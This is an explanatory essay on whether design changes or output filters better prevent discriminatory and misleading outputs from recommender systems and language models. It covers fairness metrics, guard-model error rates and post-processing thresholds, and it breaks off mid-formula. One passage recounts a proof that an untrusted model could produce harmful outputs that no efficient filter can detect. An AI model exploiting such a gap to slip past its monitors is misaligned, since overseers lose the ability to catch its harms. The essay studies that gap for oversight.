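# Preventing discriminatory and misleading outputs from recommender and generative AI systems: design or filtering?

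## What makes an output discriminatory or misleading, and where can a system be changed?

Recommender systems select and order items (posts, jobs, ads, videos) for each user. Generative models produce new text or images in response to a request. An output, whether a decision, a ranking or a piece of text, is discriminatory when it treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An output is misleading when it is false or predictably leaves its reader with a false belief.

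The people who run a system can prevent discriminatory or misleading outputs in two broad ways. They can change how the system works so that it produces fewer of them, or they can leave it alone and check its outputs. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of how a system produces an output.

### How a recommender fills a feed

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, sets out four steps. The system first gathers public posts, leaving out those that break Facebook's rules. It then collects signals about the user, such as recent likes and viewing times. Next, models predict what the user will do with each post, such as look at it for a long time, share it or take a screenshot. Finally, the system ranks the posts, with those it predicts the user will value most at the top.

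The ordering comes down to a sum. X, the social network that used to be Twitter, gives the formula in the May 2026 notes to its published code:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Of the fifteen actions the notes list, likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.15. A provocative post with chances of 5%, 4% and 0.2% scores 0.35, so it ranks higher. If a reply counted only 1, the pleasant post would rank higher, with 0.06 against −0.01, although the predictions would be the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms rank by engagement (clicks, likes,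 shares, comments and time spent) largely because they can measure it for every post. Nobody has a good way to trace one ranking decision to a user's long-term satisfaction.

Real systems add many smaller steps. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single reply through the code that X released in 2025. The reply starts as one of about 1,700 candidates. Fixed rules remove it if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate, or already seen by the viewer. A model predicts fifteen kinds of engagement, and the system adds the predictions into a score. The system then multiplies that score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because the viewer does not follow the account, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. If X has switched them on, four filters then remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The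 release contains the formula but no working weights. All thirty default to zero, and X sets the real values elsewhere. An outsider can therefore see where X could change its feed, but not how much each kind of engagement currently counts.

Some newer recommenders have fewer separate steps. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes systems that generate the identifiers of items to recommend piece by piece, as a language model generates words. In a live test at Yandex Music, *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages with one model, and active users rose by 1.41%. That model learned its ranking preferences entirely from the scores of a larger "teacher" model, so making it favour different music would probably require changing the teacher first.

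### How a language model writes an answer

A language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, takes text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Everything that happens before the model picks a token helps set those probabilities.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, divides pretraining into a main stage, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer documents. Post-training then teaches the model to answer requests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the preceding family, describes three phases of post-training. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning,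 it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it is rewarded when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, such as the result of a sum.

A company that puts the model into a product usually adds standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. The model begins generating output after it has received both.

A bad answer can originate at any of these stages, and researchers can sometimes find out which. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks how behaviour changes during the post-training of three open base models, using copies the developers saved after each stage. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model.

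### Where someone can step in

Both sequences offer roughly the same places to intervene.

| Point of intervention | In a recommender | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which past clicks and posts the models learn from | Which texts and example answers the model learns from |
| Objective | The weights on predicted actions | Which answers earn a reward in training |
| Training | A penalty for making more errors about one group | The same, or extra finetuning on chosen examples |
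| Internal state | Removing a signal of sex from a user's numerical profile | Activation editing: changing the model's internal numbers while it runs |
| Instructions | Guidance to a language model that labels posts | Standing text about how to answer |
| Post-processing | A separate score threshold for each group | The same, where the model gives scores or decisions |
| Output filter | Removing one post from the finished feed | Blocking or replacing one answer |

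Here, a design measure is a change to a system's data, objective, training, architecture or internal computation. Instructions in a prompt also count as design because they alter the computation before any output exists. They are a borderline case, however, and researchers classify them differently. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, group prompts with training data because both are inputs. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts with methods that adjust word probabilities during generation.

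An output filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces single outputs after the system has produced them. Filtering training data is a design measure, because it changes what the model learns from. For example, the OLMo 2 team filtered out training examples that mentioned a date cutoff after noticing that they were associated with models inventing cutoffs. Recommenders can filter at more than one stage. Meta excludes rule-breaking posts before ranking, while X removes posts both before and after. Only a check at the end is strictly an output filter, but the earlier checks also assess posts one at a time and have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

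The term post-processing causes more confusion because two research traditions give it different meanings. Gallegos and colleagues use it for detecting harmful words in a text and replacing them, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise applies it to finding and removing biased statements. Older work on automated decisions uses it differently. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) leave a trained model's scores unchanged and derive a new decision rule from the score and the person's group. Choosing the rule requires data on how scores, groups and true outcomes are related across a whole population, but applying it requires only a person's score and group. Below, post-processing has this second meaning, and rewriting an answer counts as filtering. Separate thresholds for each group can close a gap between groups because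 whoever sets them has data on both groups, whereas a filter that examines a single answer cannot measure the gap.

"Design" is used even more loosely in public debate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay counts content moderation policies as design. Bekavac and Mayer note that the EU's Digital Services Act lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in the risks that large platforms must assess, and the European Commission has applied the word to a badge beside an account name. Two people can therefore both call for safer design when one wants a new ranking formula and the other wants moderators to delete posts faster.

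### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Unequal treatment means treating one person worse than another in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Unequal results arise when an employer, a landlord or a piece of software applies the same neutral-looking rule to everybody and the rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. European lawyers call these direct and indirect discrimination, while American lawyers call them disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits both kinds of discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, except where a neutral rule is objectively justified. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, gives a hiring example of each: testing a skill only in certain minority applicants, and giving everyone a test that happens to eliminate minority applicants disproportionately.

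American federal agencies have been abandoning the results standard. The Education Department rescinded it in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the final rule in which the health department dropped it. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given it up, arguing that it effectively requires companies to make decisions based on race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) defends the standard, arguing that few developers set out to build a discriminatory system and that secrecy and complexity make unequal treatment hard to find. The Commission's concern does apply to post-processing, which uses group membership openly.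 But the Leadership Conference is right that looking for motives in a ranking formula will reveal little, and anyone who wants to know whether software harms a group has to look at results, whatever the law currently requires.

Looking at results requires a measure, and there are several. Write G for a person's group, R for the model's score, Ŷ = 1 for acceptance and Y = 1 for a person who would in fact do the job well. Three common definitions of fairness are then:

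Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Calibration by group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and each group g

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates (the share of good candidates who are accepted) and equal false-positive rates (the share of poor candidates who are accepted) across groups. Calibration by group requires a score of 0.8, for example, to mean an 80% chance of doing well, whichever group the person belongs to.

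In an invented example, 200 people apply to an employer, 100 from each of two groups. A model scores each applicant either 0.8 or 0.2, and the employer accepts everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, would do well | 40 | 16 |
| Score 0.8, would do badly | 10 | 4 |
| Score 0.2, would do well | 10 | 16 |
| Score 0.2, would do badly | 40 | 64 |

The scores are exactly calibrated. Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 80% would do well in both groups (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B). Among those with a score of 0.2, 20% would do well in both groups (10 of 50 and 16 of 80). Demographic parity fails because the employer accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equalized odds also fails. Applicants who would do well have an 80% chance of acceptance in group A (40 of 50) and a 50% chance in group B (16 of 32), while the false-positive rates are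 20% (10 of 50) and about 6% (4 of 68).

So the employer is right that the score means the same thing for everyone, and a good candidate from group B is also right to complain of worse odds. Better software will not generally resolve the dispute, because requirements of these kinds conflict outside special cases, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

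The employer in the example never looked at anyone's group, yet the results were still unequal. Deleting the group from the data is a popular remedy, but it often fails for a related reason. A model can work out the group from a combination of other details about a person, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings.

The employer could use post-processing to equalize acceptance rates by accepting the 20 high scorers in group B and 30 of its 80 low scorers, drawn by lot. Both groups would then have 50 acceptances. On average, only 6 of the extra 30 would do well, and group B's false-positive rate would rise to about 41%. Results of this sort lead Hardt and colleagues to reject demographic parity as a standard. The employer needs the whole table to calculate the 30, but an output filter would have to work from a single rejection letter. The letter politely reports a score of 0.2 and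 a correctly applied threshold, so it contains nothing for the filter to block.

For free text, which has no acceptances to count, Gallegos and colleagues define invariance: the answer should stay the same, by some chosen measure of similarity, when only the social group in the request changes. Researchers check this with a paired audit, in which they submit requests that are identical except for a signal of group membership and compare the results. In one of the survey's examples, a model advises a male data engineer to start by identifying useful data sources and a female data engineer to develop technical skills. Either answer would pass as sensible career advice on its own, whereas anyone can recognise a slur or a crude stereotype from the sentence that contains it.

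### Four ways to mislead

Misleading outputs differ in a similar way. For example, a drug might lower the yearly risk of stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000.

If a chatbot says that a drug prevents all strokes, someone with the trial results can show that the statement is false. But many readers who are told, correctly, that the drug halves the risk of a stroke will conclude that the benefit is large, even if it is small. To catch this, a checker has to anticipate what readers will infer as well as look up the facts.

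X's blue checkmark is a real case of this second sort. It once marked accounts that Twitter had verified, and users can now buy it with a subscription. The badge accurately shows that a user subscribes. Bekavac and Mayer recount that the European Commission nevertheless concluded that it deceives, because people still read it as a sign of verification, and fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the checkmark and two other breaches.

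A chatbot might also state that the drug works better in women when no trial has compared the sexes. This unsupported claim could turn out to be true, but the chatbot shouldn't assert it as if somebody had checked. A model's confidence should match its evidence. This is again a matter of calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims a model makes with 80% confidence should be right. The same requirement applied to applicants in the hiring table.

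Last, a user may post that the drug cures strokes, and a recommender may place the post at the top of a million feeds. The recommender's output is the ranking, not the claim, and the harm grows with the number of people the post reaches. The platform can delete the post or rank it lower, but the effects of ranking it lower are hard to predict. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, making users 10% less likely to see a post left its reach almost unchanged, while making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach to a tenth.

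### Design or filtering?

The question is which of these harms are better prevented by changing the system, and which by checking its outputs.

The best argument for design is that much of the harm cannot be found in any single output. In 2022 the US government sued Meta over its housing ads. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Meta's algorithms had delivered ads for majority-Black areas disproportionately to Black users and ads for majority-white areas to white users. A reviewer could have approved every one of those ads, because the harm was in who received which. Only a change to the delivery system, or a rule that covers all users together, can prevent that. Filters also make errors of their own, as they are often models too. Gallegos and colleagues cite findings that software for detecting toxic language misclassifies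 tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard English.

One argument for filtering is that design measures do not prevent every discriminatory or misleading output. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* notes that language models still show social biases after safety training, and developers cannot train a model against a rumour that has not started yet. A company that rents its model from a developer usually cannot retrain it, but it can add a filter that checks the model's outputs, test that filter separately and change it within hours. Filtering can work well when the harm lies in a single sentence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes methods that detect and remove biased statements as effective and accurate for certain kinds of statement, but notes that they slow down answers and can carry over mistakes from the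 reference sources they consult.

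## What can an output filter catch, and what does it miss?

An output filter uses a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, to give the finished output a score, say 0.83 for hate speech. If the score is above a threshold the operator has chosen beforehand, say 0.7, the system blocks the output, has another model rewrite it, or sends it to a person. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) lists milder options that platforms also use, such as age barriers, warning labels and leaving a post up without recommending it.

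The classifier can be as simple as a list of words. More often it is a guard model, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A general-purpose language model can also serve as the classifier if its instructions contain the policy. With any classifier, lowering the threshold for flagging an output catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

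Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 outputs (1%) are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That makes 95 correct flags and 198 false ones, so only 32% of the 293 flags are correct. If 10% of the outputs were harmful, 84% of the same filter's flags would be correct (950 of 1,130).

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The filter classifies 98% of the 10,000 outputs correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99%. A more useful measure is the ratio of false alarms to harmful outputs caught, which is about two to one. That ratio is good if a person reviews the flags, because the reviewer reads 293 texts instead of 10,000, but it may be bad if the system deletes everything it flags.

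Error rates in tests are often much higher than 5% and 2%. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guard models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety test sets. The table applies some of the measured rates to the same 10,000 outputs.

| Moderator | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
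|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented filter above | 2% | 5% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 75 | 564 | 12% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% | 81 | 960 | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 46 | 970 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 93 | 2,693 | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 92 | 8,395 | 1% |

These numbers are probably too pessimistic for everyday traffic, because the test sets include harmless requests that sound dangerous and the models are small. Guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, but two of the four missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains some of its misses.

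The best choice depends on how common harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu writes the expected cost as:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of outputs that are harmful, and λ is how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. With π at 1%, OLMo is a better choice than Gemma unless a miss is more than about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 21 times as bad, using no filter is better than using either.

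Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if the filter tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, as a company might for human review. Gemma's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all the items. OLMo's was still 24.7%.

### Explicit and implicit hate

Filters work best when the words themselves are offensive. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On long comments with explicit abuse, Amazon's service missed 8% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 8% of the rest. It missed 52% on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs. Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, missed 21% of the hateful long comments and 75% of the ToxiGen statements. One ToxiGen statement, that disabled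 children should be barred from public schools, contains no offensive word, and OLMo let it through in Hu's test.

Newer guard models catch far more implicit hate in English but also flag a lot of harmless text. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They measured how much implicit hate each system missed and how often it flagged harmless look-alikes, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. In English, PolyGuard missed under 1% of the implicit hate but flagged 61% of the look-alikes. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models missed 9% and flagged 26%.

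A different threshold would not have solved the problem for either model. When compared on a random hateful case and a random harmless look-alike, PolyGuard gave the hateful one the higher score 87% of the time, and Qwen3Guard did so 84% of the time. Individual native speakers who judged the same cases one by one reached a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases). Results were worse in other languages, where Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters.

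These results warrant some caution. The guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, so hate-speech moderation is outside their intended task. The authors also have ties to a company that develops moderation software, although they tested none of its products.

Small changes to a text can also cause a filter to misclassify it. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested four commercial classifiers with such changes and reports significant weaknesses, though some of the changes may have altered how harmful the text was.

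### Two employers, one pile of letters

Unlike hate speech, discrimination often isn't present in the text. In the hiring example, the employer accepted 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B, so it sent 70 acceptances and 130 rejections. A second employer that accepted 35 applicants from each group and used the same two form letters would also send 70 acceptances and 130 rejections.

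A filter that checks one letter at a time receives the same letters from both employers, so it has to give the same results for both, even though the first employer has a 30-point gap in acceptance rates and the second has none. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the letters don't contain the information needed to detect the gap. Adding each applicant's group to the letter wouldn't help much either, because both employers reject many people from group B, and any one of those rejections may be proper.

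The same difficulty arises when a language model acts on someone's behalf. *AgentFairBench* (2026) argues that a model's actions should be tested directly, because its wording can be even-handed when its actions are not.

A monitor can look for bias by counting decisions instead of reading letters. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that follow a long sequence of events from a system whose model is unknown. After each event, the monitor updates its estimate of how biased the system has been so far and gives a bound on the error. The method assumes that the system behaves as a Markov chain, meaning that what happens next depends only on its current state. *FairMon* (2026) describes a tool that monitors running decision systems in this way and plots the results.

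Comparing acceptance rates between groups works, but it takes a fair number of decisions. If acceptance rates are 50% and 20% after only ten applicants from each group, the 95% margin of error on the 30-point gap is roughly 40 points, so chance could explain it. With the same rates after 100 applicants from each group, the margin is about 13 points.

The more groups a tester compares, the more likely a large gap is to appear by chance. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Sabadin and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten groups of 100 cases each, all with a true error rate of 10%. On average, the measured error rates of the best and worst groups differed by 9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points worse than the others, a tester needs about 200 cases per group, and about 800 for a 5-point difference. The paper therefore treats a measured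 gap as one input to the decision about whether to act, since a company can waste effort or make its model less accurate by reacting to noise, or leave people harmed by ignoring a lasting gap.

Unlike a filter, a monitor also needs a record of every decision and each person's group, which a company may not know or may not want to store. To check equalized odds, it also needs to know who would have done the job well, and an employer rarely learns that about the people it rejects. Unequal selection rates can amount to illegal discrimination in hiring, but a monitor may have no decisions to count when a system produces free text. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) points out that a generated text, such as a summary, often has no clear link to a decision. Paired audits of hiring tools avoid some of these problems by comparing the results for test applications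 that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

Monitoring can therefore find the gap even though no single rejection letter reveals it, but it can't close the gap. Blocking some of the letters wouldn't close it either, because the error isn't in any individual letter. The employer has to change the scores or the rule for using them, which means design or post-processing.

### A filter for falsehood needs the facts

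False statements are in the text too, but they can look just like true ones. For example, a report might say that a drug lowers the yearly risk of stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each 10,000 were changed to 1,000, the vocabulary and tone would stay the same, and only someone with the trial results could tell which version was true. A filter for false statements therefore needs the facts, and often better facts than the model has, because it has to catch the model's errors. Anyone who has those facts could also give them to the model before it answers, which would be a design measure.

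Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. A program can confirm a sum, or look up whether a quotation appears in the document cited for it. A second model can also catch errors without being better than the first, if it makes different ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 100 are false. A checker that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would catch 90 of the false claims and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of its flags would be right. It would catch far fewer false claims if both models had learned the same mistakes from the same texts.

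In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) treat the correct statements as an unknown language that a detector has to learn from examples. They proved that, for most collections of possible languages, a detector cannot reliably identify made-up statements if it learns only from correct examples. If experts also supply labelled examples of errors, reliable detection becomes possible for every countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). In practice, someone who knows the subject has to mark the mistakes, and nobody will have done that for a rumour that has just started.

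### Unequal errors in the filter itself

A filter can also discriminate, because it makes decisions about people's speech. Sabadin and colleagues recount the best-known early evidence, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) by Sap and colleagues. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. This bias came partly from the labels people had given the training examples. When Sap and colleagues told labellers a tweet's likely dialect, the labellers were significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

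Later systems still have this problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same 20 messages in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American Vernacular English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about 9 percentage points. Because the content was the same, the difference must come from the dialect. But Törnberg constructed the messages from documented features of the dialect, so the gap could be larger or smaller in ordinary posts.

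A filter can also flag text because it mentions a group. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in guard models. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people. Llama Guard flagged 30% of sentences mentioning women and 19% of those mentioning men. These rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary text, because all the sentences came from the web and had already been flagged by at least one filter for cleaning training data. The sentences also differed in more than the group they mentioned. In a sample of 500, two student annotators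 would have kept 91% of the text that guard models flagged. This suggests that the models flag much more than they should, but two people's judgments are a weak basis for a standard.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder to filter. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the outputs of eight language models and moderation systems, plus Perspective, with community members' majority judgments of 300 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and they did worst on the n-word. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected those judgments from 21 community members and found that they agreed little with one another, least of all about the n-word. The majority judgment is therefore an uncertain standard,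 and no filter could agree with every member. But their disagreement hardly justifies the result for WildGuard, one of the eight systems, which flagged every reclaimed use.

Small differences in error rates add up over many posts. If the earlier filter, which catches 95 of 100 harmful outputs, wrongly flagged 2% of harmless posts in one dialect and 4% in another, it would raise 198 false alarms per 10,000 posts in the first and 396 in the second. About 32% of its flags would be correct in the first dialect and 19% in the second. Each mistaken flag might look like an ordinary error, so the filter's operator needs the same statistics as the employer to notice the pattern.

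The remedy may be to redesign the filter. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxicity while relying less on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms for text in that dialect, with little loss of accuracy in detecting hate speech.

### Why use a filter anyway?

Even an excellent filter may miss some harmful text. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an untrusted model could exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones without access to the model's internals. So no such filter can be guaranteed to work for every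 possible model. The proof doesn't predict how many slurs or invented quotations a particular company's filter will miss, which only testing can show.

The same researchers note that filters still matter because many generative models are proprietary and outsiders cannot audit them. Filters with a policy written in plain language are also especially quick to change. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use (a measure that combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right) rose from 0.45 to 0.64 without retraining. However, ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, so the filter became more lenient without getting better at telling them apart from reclaimed ones. Still, anyone can read the policy and see what changed. Llama Guard 3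 and WildGuard offered no comparable way to adjust their judgments in the test.

Many companies will soon have to replace a filter. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Customers will need to choose new thresholds, since a score of 0.7 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Hu found that adjusting a model's confidence with a single number, fitted on labelled examples, cut its calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The adjustment changed none of the model's decisions, so its false alarms and misses stayed the same. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, advised customers against fully automatic moderation and recommended keeping people involved to limit the damage from mistakes.

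## Must fairness be trained in, or can decisions be corrected afterwards?

The employer in the hiring example can close its gap by changing its scores or its rule for using them, and anyone who uses a model to score people for loans, jobs or medical care has the same choice. In the largest test of the two approaches, changing how a model learns worked no better than adjusting its decisions afterwards, at least for data in tables. Many researchers had assumed for years that it would work better.

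### Before, during or after training

Pre-processing changes the training data. Reweighing, for example, weakens the link between group and outcome by giving more weight to rare combinations of the two, such as successful applicants from a group in which few succeed. A more drastic method, learned fair representations, replaces each person's record with a new one that hides their group but keeps what is useful for the prediction.

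In-processing changes the training itself. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that grows with its errors. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, describe two ways to bring in fairness. The developer can set a limit on unfairness that the model must respect, or add a penalty to the loss:

quantity to minimise = loss + λ × unfairness

Unfairness might be the gap in true-positive rates between two groups, and λ controls how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink it. One common method, exponentiated gradient reduction, repeatedly alternates between training a model to make few errors and raising the penalty for any remaining gap.

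Post-processing changes only the rule for turning scores into decisions. It is inexpensive, and a company can apply it to a rented model that it cannot retrain.

### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues show how the employer, which now accepts everyone who scores 0.8, could find the best rule that satisfies equalized odds. Each threshold gives a group one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates, and choosing randomly between thresholds gives the pairs in between. The employer picks the pair achievable in both groups that leads to the fewest errors. In this example, it would accept all 20 high scorers in group B and six or seven randomly chosen low scorers out of 80. In group A, it would accept only about 34 of the 50 high scorers, also chosen at random.

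| | One threshold | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, group A | 80% | 54% |
| True-positive rate, group B | 50% | 54% |
| False-positive rate, group A | 20% | 14% |
| False-positive rate, group B | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions among 200 applicants | 40 | about 54 |
| Accepted applicants who would do well, group A | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted applicants who would do well, group B | 80% | 65% |

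Good candidates from group B gain little, and the groups become more equal mostly because more good candidates from group A are rejected. This happens because the scores are less informative about group B, and equalized odds limits every group to the accuracy the scores allow for the worst-predicted group. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive, because poor predictions now hurt the employer, who can improve them by collecting better data.

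They also propose a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. To compare the costs, they used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender that profits if at least 82% of borrowers keep up with their debts. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white people. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

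### Equal errors or equal meaning

The last two rows of the table show another drawback. Before the correction, an accepted applicant from either group had an 80% chance of doing well. Afterwards, the chance was still 80% for group A but only 65% for group B.

Simple counting explains why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applicants who would do well, and let v be the share of its accepted applicants who would do well. Then:

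false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The base rate is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Under the single threshold, v is 0.8 in both groups, so the formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 20% for group A and 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.47 = 6% for group B. If the employer kept v at 0.8 and also equalized the true-positive rates, group B's false-positive rate would have to be less than half of group A's. The groups can match on v, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate only if their base rates are equal, every accepted applicant does well, or the employer accepts no good applicants.

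Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several fairness measures conflict in this way (recounted in Narla, 2026, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar conflict for calibrated scores. Training fairness in does not avoid the conflict, because the formula applies to any set of decisions, however the employer made them.

### The 11,000-model test

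Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to check the many papers that claimed to improve on post-processing. They argue that earlier studies often compared fairness methods that started from models of different quality. They also argue that these studies compared post-processing that removed a gap between groups completely with methods that only reduced it, although removing it completely usually lowers accuracy more.

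They tested four standard kinds of model, alone and combined with five pre-processing and in-processing methods. Some combinations were impossible, which left 20 pairings. They trained 50 versions of each pairing, with different settings, in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. The scenarios came from six datasets, mostly American census data, with tasks such as predicting income, employment or health coverage. The main experiments compared error rates across four racial groups.

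To compare the models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt used a step they call unprocessing, which means choosing new thresholds for each group to make a model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. Suppose model 1 is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap in error rates, while model 2 is 77% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises model 2's accuracy only to 79%, its underlying scores are probably worse than model 1's. Model 1, post-processed to a 5-point gap, should then be at least as accurate as the original model 2.

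In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate. They then post-processed that model to every level of fairness, from its original gap down to zero in steps of one percentage point. On held-out test data, it matched or beat every other model at every level, within the margin of error.

Fairness training can still be useful because it can produce better scores. In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since exponentiated gradient reduction took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Once the scores were good, thresholds were enough to equalize the errors.

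### Why good scores are enough

Theory predicts this result for a model whose scores are close to ideal. An ideal score is the true probability of a good outcome given everything in a person's file, including their group. An employer who has that score can learn nothing more about the outcome from the rest of the file.

An employer could replace any fair rule that uses the whole file with one that uses only the ideal score and group. For each applicant, the employer would pick at random another person with the same score and group, and apply the original rule to that person's file. On average, the new rule has the same error rates as the original. So no fair rule, including one learned through in-processing, can beat the best fair rule based on ideal scores and group membership.

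Real scores are not ideal, but Hardt and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

extra loss ≤ 2√2 × d

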